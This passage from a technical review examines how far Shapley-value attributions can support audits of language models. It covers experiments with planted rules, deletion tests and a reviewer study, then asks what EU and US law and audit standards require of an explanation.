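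Results were much weaker when the model used its own medical knowledge. Delaunay generated emergency notes in which one or two sentences, such as a report of very low blood pressure, determined the right answer. For the smallest model, about 48% of Kernel SHAP's top words came from those sentences, compared with 55% when words were ranked by the effect of leaving them out and 33% when they were ranked at random. These results are harder to interpret because a model can reach the right answer from other words.

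An auditor could not work out the rule from the credits alone, even if they were perfect. Suppose the score is 1 for "immediate" and 0 otherwise. Two code words each get half the credit whether either one is enough to produce "immediate" or both are required, but deleting one word reverses the answer only if both are required. Delaunay therefore computed Shapley interactions, which are negative for interchangeable words and positive for words required together. On the probability scale, the interactions identified the rule in 82% of cases with two interchangeable words and 57% of cases with three. Switching to log-odds raised these figures to 100% and 89%, but lowered the figure for words required together from 100% to 92%.

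### Recovering planted rules with RuleSHAP

In *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?*, Sovrano (2025) tested whether attribution methods could discover causes that operate across thousands of prompts, for example whether a model writes differently when a topic is uncommon. The study used GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two sizes of Llama 3.1, all now old models. Each model explained between 4,179 and 10,544 topics related to climate, health and gender equality.

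SHAP needs numerical inputs and outputs, so Sovrano converted the text in four steps:

1. Each model rated every topic from 1 to 5 on 11 properties, such as how common, positive or controversial it was.
2. A program compared the ratings with a planted condition and added the matching instruction to the prompt, for example to answer in a single sentence.
3. The model wrote its explanation. Software measured the length, readability, sentiment and subjectivity of the text, and a language model graded it for three kinds of misleading writing.
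4. The attribution methods received the resulting table of numbers and had to work out which ratings had affected which measurements.

The simplest condition depended only on how common the topic was. A harder one required long explanations of topics that were both uncommon and fairly positive, and added negative framing for the most positive ones. The hardest also required convoluted language when a topic's rating for interdisciplinarity was 1, 3 or 5, but not 2 or 4. The conditions gave 14 planted rules to find, counting one for each measurement that a condition should affect.

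*RuleFit*, an existing method, grows boosted trees on the table, treats each path through a tree as a possible rule, and keeps the rules that best predict a measurement. Sovrano's *RuleSHAP* extends this by averaging the size of each property's SHAP credit over all topics, then favouring properties with large averages both when growing the trees and when selecting the final rules.

| Method | What counts as a success | One property | Two properties | Hardest rules |
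|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Top property is part of the planted rule | 40% | 40% | 37% |
| RuleFit | Top rule matches the planted rule exactly | 40% | 32% | 27% |
| RuleSHAP | Top rule matches the planted rule exactly | 67% | 72% | 40% |

The first row is not comparable with the others, because naming one relevant property out of 11 is much easier than stating a whole rule with its thresholds. A random guess would succeed 18% of the time when two properties matter, so plain SHAP's result is modest. On the simplest condition, the published scores imply that it ranked commonness first for two of the five models, second for GPT-3.5 Turbo, fourth for the larger Llama and seventh for the smaller one. The smaller Llama's explanations varied only weakly with commonness, so the low ranking may be partly due to the planting. RuleSHAP still recovered two of the three simplest rules from that model's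 data.

RuleSHAP outperforms RuleFit mainly at recovering the exact rule. Sovrano also checked whether each method's top rule picked out the same topics as the planted condition, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. RuleSHAP scored 0.76 and RuleFit 0.75. RuleSHAP also returned between 943 and 2,316 rules per model, and an auditor who didn't know the planted conditions would have to decide which rules to believe.

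### What a table of past answers leaves unproved

In Sovrano's experiment, the program applied the planted condition and gave the language model only a plain instruction to write briefly or at length. The program used the same ratings that the attribution methods later received, so the true cause was always one of their 11 columns. In a real audit, the true cause may be missing from the columns. If a model wrote differently about topics popular with older people, and no column recorded that popularity, the methods could only attribute the difference to columns that happened to correlate with it.

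Sovrano used the results for the most similar real topics in place of the altered inputs that SHAP uses, instead of asking the language model again. The credits therefore describe patterns in answers the model had already given. They can suggest that commonness matters, but another property that varies with commonness could be responsible.

Sovrano also applied RuleSHAP to ordinary answers with nothing planted. For the smaller Llama, the effects of the extracted rules had the same direction in 97% of checks on new topics, which is good evidence of a stable pattern. In a follow-up, Sovrano took 173 topics selected by one rule and told the model to write about them objectively. Average subjectivity fell from 0.53 to 0.15. This shows that the instruction works on those topics, but not that the properties in the rule had made the original answers subjective. Sovrano advises treating extracted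 rules as "audit hypotheses to be validated with targeted counterfactual tests".

### Edits with a known effect

Another way to know the cause is to edit a text and check whether the attribution method detects the change. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) did this with 100 pairs of texts that differed by one edit. The players were features of the model's internal activity, and the score measured how well SHAP ranked the features affected by the edit above random ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, SHAP scored 0.79 for edits that inserted text and 0.52 for edits that removed it. Weak edits don't explain the low score for removals, because removals moved the output in the expected direction slightly more often than insertions did (77% against 70%).

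In *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks*, Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested whether *FeatureSHAP*, their adaptation of TokenSHAP to larger pieces of a programming prompt, avoids giving credit to text that doesn't matter. They inserted irrelevant sentences, such as "Zebras navigate labyrinthine caves using sonar echoes that humans cannot perceive", and kept only the cases in which the model's output was identical with and without the sentence. The inserted sentence's median share of credit was zero for every model and task, and its mean share was between 1% and 5%. Assigning credit at random gave it 16% to 19%.

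The filter may have guaranteed much of this result, so it may support claims of non-reliance less strongly than it appears to. Vitale and colleagues describe computing exact values, yet they also report a sampling ratio of zero. With that setting, TokenSHAP scores only prompts with a single piece removed. Removing the zebra sentence restores the original prompt, which was already known from the filter to give the same output. If the experiment used that setting, the sentence was almost certain to receive a credit near zero.

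A harder version of the test took the irrelevant text from other programming prompts. Vitale and colleagues also asked GPT-5 mini to guess the credits from the prompt and the output. FeatureSHAP was significantly better in six of eight comparisons, but the average differences were small, and in three comparisons GPT-5 mini gave the irrelevant text less credit on average than FeatureSHAP did. A model that only read the prompt and output could therefore do nearly as well on this test as a method that ran many altered versions of the prompt.

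### Insertion and deletion tests

Most evaluations of attribution methods have no planted cause. They use a *deletion test*, which removes inputs in order of credit, highest first, and records the score after each step. If *T<sub>k</sub>* is the set of the *k* highest-ranked players, the result is

$$\text{deletion score} = \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{k=0}^{n} v(N \setminus T_k)$$

A lower average is better because it means the score fell early. An *insertion test* starts from an empty input and adds the players in the same order, and an early rise in the score is better.

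The formula contains the value function *v*. If the test and the attribution remove inputs in the same way, they use the same game, so the test can't reveal that the game was a poor choice. Suppose a loan prompt has two players, the applicant's name and income. The model ignores names, so any real name gives the same log-odds of approval, but replacing the name with a placeholder changes them.

| Replaced by a placeholder | Log-odds of approval |
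|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 |
| Name | −1 |
| Income | 1 |
| Both | −2 |

The name gets a credit of 3 and the income gets 1. A deletion test with the same placeholder confirms this order, since removing the name first gives an average of −1/3 and removing the income first gives +1/3. An auditor could report that the model relies on the applicant's name and cite the test as validation, but trying a few other names would show that this claim is false.

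Deletion tests are only partly circular, because they can still expose a bad ranking within the chosen game. In Delaunay's notes with two interchangeable code words, ranking words by the effect of leaving each one out gave a deletion score of 0.277 and Kernel SHAP gave 0.077, which agrees with the known answer. Deletion tests can also catch rankings distorted by sampling error.

Madsen and colleagues distinguish *validity*, which requires that training cover the altered inputs, from *agreement*, which means that the credits predict the effects of the chosen changes. A deletion test measures only agreement. For example, *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) replaces whole sentences of a prompt with end-of-sequence tokens, most important first, and tracks the probability of the output. Its method won all 40 comparisons. The paper concludes that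 the method better captures the models' causal reasoning, but the comparisons show only that it better predicts the effect of putting end-of-sequence tokens in the middle of a prompt.

Delaunay's results for a task about whether one sentence follows from another depended on how words were removed. Delaunay measured the average fall in the answer's probability after removing between 1% and 50% of the words. When the words were deleted, the fall was 0.66 with Kernel SHAP's ranking and 0.20 with a random one. When a mask marker replaced each removed word, the figures were 0.58 and 0.30. Random removal lowered the probability more with markers than with deletion, so some of the fall probably came from the markers and not from the missing words.

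A test is more independent if it removes inputs differently than the attribution method does. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh ran such a test, using editor models to rewrite the top-ranked words into fluent text, and found that Kernel SHAP's ranking did no better than a random one.

### Changing the suspected input directly

An auditor who suspects that a model relies on one input can test this by changing that input, without computing Shapley credits. In Delaunay's notes with a single code word, removing the word cut the probability of "immediate" from about 0.98 to below 0.01, so two model calls were enough to prove reliance. With two suspected words, the credits could not show whether either word is enough or the model needs both, but four prompts can (both words, each alone, and neither).

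Changing the input directly also lets the auditor use realistic text, such as another name or a lower income, so the result doesn't depend on how the model handles gaps in the text. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem supports direct evaluation. The two methods disagree on Mohammadi's sentence about being a consumer, which had a large effect but received little Shapley credit.

It is hard to know which pieces to change. Blanking each of 49 pieces and every pair of them takes 1,225 model calls, which is practical. Adding every group of three brings the total to nearly 20,000, and even that could miss a fact that appears five times, because the model might need only one of the copies. Kernel SHAP helps because it removes many pieces at once. An auditor could use it to draw up a shortlist, then change the shortlisted pieces separately and together, and present those results as the evidence. The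 credits would then only have to be accurate enough to identify pieces worth testing. A shortlist is less helpful for a claim of non-reliance, because the model may have relied on a piece that the shortlist missed.

### What reviewers do with Shapley explanations

An accurate attribution can still mislead its reader. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* with 37 participants who reviewed cases scored by a risk model. Only five were professional fraud analysts, but 25 already knew about Shapley values. The participants completed 3,735 reviews of cases from a company's card-payment data and four public datasets on maternal health, income and credit.

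For each case, participants saw the model's risk score and the applicant's or customer's data. Most reviews also included a bar chart of the four largest credits, with a short sentence explaining each. Participants then chose "risk" or "no risk", rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and said whether the explanation was clear or confusing. The researchers varied the value function at random while keeping the screen the same, and compared the results with reviews that had no explanation.

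The table gives *odds ratios*. A value of 1.5 for confidence means the odds of a higher confidence rating were 1.5 times the odds without an explanation. Clarity has no such baseline, so its ratios compare each version with the average explanation. The last column shows how often the input with the largest displayed credit also had the largest credit in a careful Kernel SHAP calculation.

| What replaced absent inputs | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity | Top input matched |
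|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 | 90% |
| Averages | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 | 83% |
| Uniformly random values | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 | 86% |
| Data (marginal) | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 | 80% |
| Data, each input drawn separately | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 | 82% |
| Data, given the present inputs (conditional) | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 | 63% |
| An altered case with a different prediction | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 | 53% |
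| Cases with scores in a chosen range | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 | 90% |

No version reliably improved accuracy. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues single out three that substantially raised confidence: averages, conditional values and altered cases. They see a risk of *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. Higher confidence without higher accuracy is a reason to worry about this, but a finding that people accept wrong scores more often when shown an explanation would be more direct evidence.

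The study found no improvement in accuracy, but it could have missed a moderate one. The best version had an odds ratio of 1.19, and its standard error of 0.23 implies a 95% interval from about 0.8 to 1.7.

Approximation error complicates the comparison between versions, as the last column of the table shows. To produce explanations within milliseconds, the researchers trained neural networks to predict the Shapley values. For two of the three versions that raised confidence most, the network identified the wrong top input in more than a third of cases, so some of the apparent effect of the value function may be due to approximation error. The rise in participants' confidence is also concerning in itself, because the explanations they saw were so often wrong about the top input.

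Deletion and insertion scores did not predict what participants thought of an explanation. Replacing absent inputs with zeros gave the best deletion score and the lowest clarity. The version with the best insertion score was also among the most confusing. The tests may still be valid checks on a ranking, but a good score is no reason to expect that a reader will understand the explanation.

### From risk scores to language-model audits

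These results apply only partly to audits of language models. Participants judged cases, such as whether a payment was fraudulent, while an auditor judges the model. Someone could learn from the credits that a model relies heavily on a customer's age and still be no better at spotting fraud. The inputs also had familiar names and the chart showed only four of them, whereas a prompt may have dozens of pieces whose meanings depend on one another. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues acknowledge that results may differ for language. The warning that a reader's confidence is poor evidence of an explanation's value still applies, since it does not depend on the data being in a table.

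Vitale and colleagues do report a benefit for language models. They surveyed 37 software engineers and researchers from their own academic network, each of whom looked at six examples of code or summaries written by GPT-4.1 nano, with the credits shown as coloured highlights. Participants said the highlights were meaningful and helped them decide whether to accept the output. This is evidence that programmers like having the credits, but the survey had no comparison group without highlights and collected opinions instead of measuring whether anyone caught more errors. It also asked whether the most strongly highlighted parts were the most important ones behind the model's output, and participants could judge this only by what seemed plausible.

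A study closer to an audit would combine the two kinds of test in this section. Researchers could plant a rule in some models and not in others, give auditors the prompts and answers with or without Shapley credits, and count how many correctly identify the rule. They could also ask the auditors how confident they are, to see whether the credits raise confidence only when the auditors are right.

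## What laws, courts and audit standards ask of an explanation

If a bank turns down an applicant on a language model's advice, the applicant may ask why the model gave that advice, as may the bank's regulator or, if the applicant sues, a judge. The applicant wants an *explanation* clear enough to understand and contest. The regulator and the judge want *proof* that the model does or doesn't behave in some way, and the losing side will try to challenge it. An auditor starting an investigation needs only a *lead*, a reason to test one part of the prompt before another. Someone could offer the same Shapley credit for any of these purposes, but it would have to meet a very different standard for each.

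### Privacy law in the European Union

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes a significant decision about them entirely by automated means. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) clarified what this covers in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month, based on an automated credit score from Dun & Bradstreet. According to the judgment, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain data about her equal weight. The information it sent also suggested that her credit was very good, although its profiling had classed her as not creditworthy.

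An expert for the Vienna court thought the company should disclose her data, the formula, the value she received on each factor, and the ranges of data that get the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so she could check the answer.

The CJEU instead held that the woman was entitled to an account of the procedure and principles "actually applied", concise and plain enough for her to understand which of her data the company had used. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would meet this standard. The judges added that the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

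This covers two audit claims, one about what the model relied on and one about how changing an input would affect its output. Marginal credits could help with the first. Running the model again with a higher income or a different payment record would be more reliable for the second, and the result would be easier to understand than a chart of credits. In the study of risk scores, such charts sometimes raised reviewers' confidence without reliably improving their accuracy.

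The CJEU set no numerical limit on error, but its phrase "actually applied" sets a strict standard. A bank that computed attributions from a surrogate, or from a small open model used in place of the real one, would be describing a procedure it had not used to make the decision.

The applicant may never see enough to check the explanation. If a company says the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the applicant can see. The CJEU also ruled out an Austrian provision that, as a rule, refused access when it would compromise a trade secret.

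### The AI Act's right to explanation

The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that also covers decisions in which a person acts on a system's output, such as when a loan officer follows a model's advice. Under Springlex's text of *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, the affected person can ask the organisation using the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most of the systems listed as high-risk in the Act's Annex III, which includes uses in employment, education and access to essential services.

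Naming the main elements of a decision is close to ranking them, and rankings are among the harder claims to support with Shapley values. The decision is also the bank's, and credits for pieces of a prompt can describe only the model's part in it. They would miss a loan officer's own reasons or a lending limit that the bank applied afterwards.

It is unclear whether anyone can use the right to explanation yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules in Chapter III that classify Annex III systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027. The European Commission's *Article 86* page places the right in Chapter IX, which the postponement does not affect, and the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026. The right therefore seems to apply already, but the classification it depends on does not. Systems already in use when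 the classification rules start to apply will come under the Act only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

Even a good explanation would not prove that the bank had obeyed the law. Similarly, the Act's drafters wrote in a recital (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu) that meeting the Act's transparency duties does not indicate that a system's use or output is lawful.

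The Omnibus gives the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, new powers to obtain evidence. The Office can order companies to give it access to their systems, explain them, and keep the data and documents it needs. It can also appoint independent experts and auditors, and fine companies that disobey or supply misleading information. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Office supervises systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or corporate group developed both. It also supervises AI in the largest online platforms. A bank that builds a loan adviser on another company's model would normally answer to a national authority instead.

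### Guidance for US banks

Three US agencies jointly issued the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* on 17 April 2026, replacing the 2011 guidance known as SR 11-7 (cover letter, Federal Reserve, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026). The agencies mention "interpretability measures" as one practical way to check that a model's design is sound when evaluating the theory behind it is less useful. They don't specify any measure or how accurate it must be.

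The agencies describe "effective challenge" as critical analysis by experts who are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing in the bank to get changes made. They say banks should also validate models from outside suppliers, even if the supplier keeps its code, data or methods private.

The agencies exclude generative and agentic AI from the guidance, so it would cover Tree SHAP on a boosted-tree credit model but not an attribution for a language model's prompt. They leave banks to choose suitable controls for those excluded systems. The guidance is not enforceable, although supervisors can still act on unsafe practices and violations of law. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC, which supervises national banks, also withdrew guidance from 1997 on examining credit-scoring models. The OCC said that the agencies planned to request information about banks' use of AI,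 including generative AI.

### Evidence in US federal courts

An auditor who gives an expert opinion about Shapley credits in a US federal court must satisfy Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The testimony must help the court, rest on sufficient facts or data, and use reliable methods that the auditor has applied reliably to the case. Reliable application is likely to be the hardest condition to meet. A judge could accept Kernel SHAP as a reliable way to estimate Shapley values and still reject an auditor's claim that zero credit for age shows the model ignored an applicant's age.

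In *Daubert* (1993), the Supreme Court told judges that they could also consider a method's known or potential error rate. A confidence interval for the credits would give only part of this information, since it covers sampling error in one game. The more relevant figure is how often auditors using these credits reach a false conclusion about a model. Tests with planted causes come closest to measuring this, but they have covered only a few models and tasks, and have mostly scored rankings rather than auditors' conclusions.

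A proposed Rule 707 would hold machine-generated evidence to the same standard as expert testimony (Stone, *New Evidence Rule 707 Would Set Standards for AI-Generated Courtroom Evidence*). It would apply when a party offers such evidence without an expert witness (UIC Law Library, *Proposed New FRE 707*), so it could cover a SHAP chart that a company submits with no one to defend it.

The proposal has stalled. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee responsible for the federal rules sent it back for revision and further study in June 2026. Lexvisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that a meeting with technical experts and practitioners was due on 15 October. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimates that any version is more than three years from taking effect.

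The existing Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9) covers how to authenticate the output of a process or system. The essay *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses the criticism that the rule's text conflates authentication with reliability. The distinction matters for attributions because an auditor can use saved logs to show that a chart came from a particular run of the SHAP library, but would need other evidence that the attributions support a claim about the model.

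### Explanation, proof and lead

None of these rules names Shapley values or any other attribution method. The table compares what they ask for instead.

| Rule and purpose | Audit claims | Error | Relevance | Reproducibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR right of access (explanation) | Reliance; effect of a change | Must describe the procedure actually applied | Must help the person contest the decision | Regulator or court can see protected details |
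| AI Act, Article 86 (explanation) | Reliance; ranking | No limit stated | Must cover the system's role and the decision's main elements | No requirement stated |
| AI Office powers (proof) | Any that bear on compliance | Fines for incorrect or misleading information | Must concern duties under the Act | Office can order access and appoint experts |
| US bank guidance (proof) | None specified | Validation should find errors and limitations | Tests should fit the model's purpose | Independent experts should challenge the model |
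| Rule 702 (proof) | Whichever the expert asserts | Reliable method, reliably applied | Must help the court | No rerun required, but the other side can contest the method |

No rule in the table governs attributions used only as leads, and none seems necessary. If a Shapley value points to the applicant's postcode, the auditor can test the model with other postcodes. A wrong lead wastes only the time spent on those tests, and their results are the proof if the lead is right.

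A missed lead is more serious if the auditor clears the model because no forbidden characteristic received much credit. The auditor is then treating a list of leads as evidence that the model does not rely on those characteristics.

### The reporting checklist, applied to a loan prompt

Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist for authors and reviewers that is closer to a technical standard than any of these laws, though no professional body has ratified it. Its ten items cover the question, the method and the evidence. Their two worked examples are a tree model for credit risk and an image classifier. They call attribution for large language models largely an open problem and recommend no method for it.

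Suppose that a bank's language model answers "approve" or "refuse", and an auditor reports a credit of 0.9 for the part of the prompt that gives the applicant's payment record. A completed checklist might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| 1. Model and output | Model name, dated version and system prompt; log-odds of "approve" over "refuse" for one application |
| 2. Features | 14 blocks of text, including the payment record; instructions stay fixed; credits keep their signs and are not rescaled |
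| 3. Reference | 20 past applications, drawn at random |
| 4. Value function | Marginal: absent blocks come from a past application, whatever the present blocks contain |
| 5. Coalitions | All 16,384, scored with each past application |
| 6. Axioms | Efficiency, symmetry, dummy and additivity |
| 7. Approximation | About 328,000 model calls; no error from sampling coalitions; standard error of 0.10 from the choice of past applications |
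| 8. Sanity check | Whether the credits change when the model's weights are random |
| 9. Faithfulness and stability | A deletion test with realistic replacement text; credits recomputed after trivial changes to the instructions |
| 10. Known failure modes | Opposite effects can cancel; mixed applications may contradict themselves |

The marginal credit is the average of 20 single-reference credits, one for each past application. If those credits have a standard deviation of 0.45, the standard error in item 7 is 0.45/√20, or about 0.10, and the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.7 to 1.1. Sarpong and Commey leave the standard error out of their own credit-risk example. They enter "no sampling error" for Tree SHAP values based on 1,000 reference cases, but Tree SHAP removes only the error from sampling coalitions, and the error from sampling reference cases remains.

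Some items are a poor fit for language models. For item 1, Sarpong and Commey ask for the architecture and training data, which the provider of a closed model may not reveal. A practical substitute is to record the model's dated version and save every prompt and score.

Item 8 calls for randomising either the model's weights or its training data, to catch attribution methods that barely respond to what the model has learned. Shapley credits are computed directly from the model's scores, so they would nearly always pass the weight test, and an auditor can't randomise the weights of a closed model anyway. Randomising the training data would mean retraining the model. Planting a code word with a known effect, as Delaunay did in medical notes, would be a harder test to pass and needs no access to the weights.

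The most important omission for an audit is a statement of the claim that the credit is supposed to prove. In this example, the claim could be that the payment record raised the log-odds of approval compared with the records in past applications, on average over the 14-block game. If the auditor wants to claim instead that the model would have refused the applicant with a worse record, the report should include the model's answer to the prompt containing that worse record.

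### Who should choose the settings and run the calculation

A company that controls these choices can influence the result, so an independent auditor should make them and rerun the calculation.

The auditor's choice of players, references, output and number of calls can also lead to a striking result, even unintentionally. It is sensible to fix these choices in writing before computing any credits. Later changes may be justified, for example if a reference turns out to contain an error, but the report should give both sets of results.

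The company must provide the version of the model that customers use, including any hidden instructions, and keep it available until the audit ends. It should also give the auditor access to the model's probabilities. The company's staff may know that some combinations of blocks never occur, such as a retired applicant with a current employer. The auditor should hear objections of this kind before choosing the references, and record any they reject.

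Sometimes the auditor's credits will differ from those the company has already published. Sarpong and Commey suggest first checking that both calculations explain the same output and use the same players, then comparing the value functions and references, and then measuring the approximation error in each calculation against a larger run. The auditor should report a real disagreement only if none of these accounts for the gap.

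If the company credits the payment record with 0.1 and the auditor credits it with 0.9, for instance, the company may have divided the probability of approval instead of the log-odds. Both figures could then be correct, and the auditor would have no grounds to accuse the company of a false report. If the settings match and the gap persists in larger runs, they can compare their saved scores coalition by coalition. They could tell from the first prompt with different scores whether they had tested different versions of the model.
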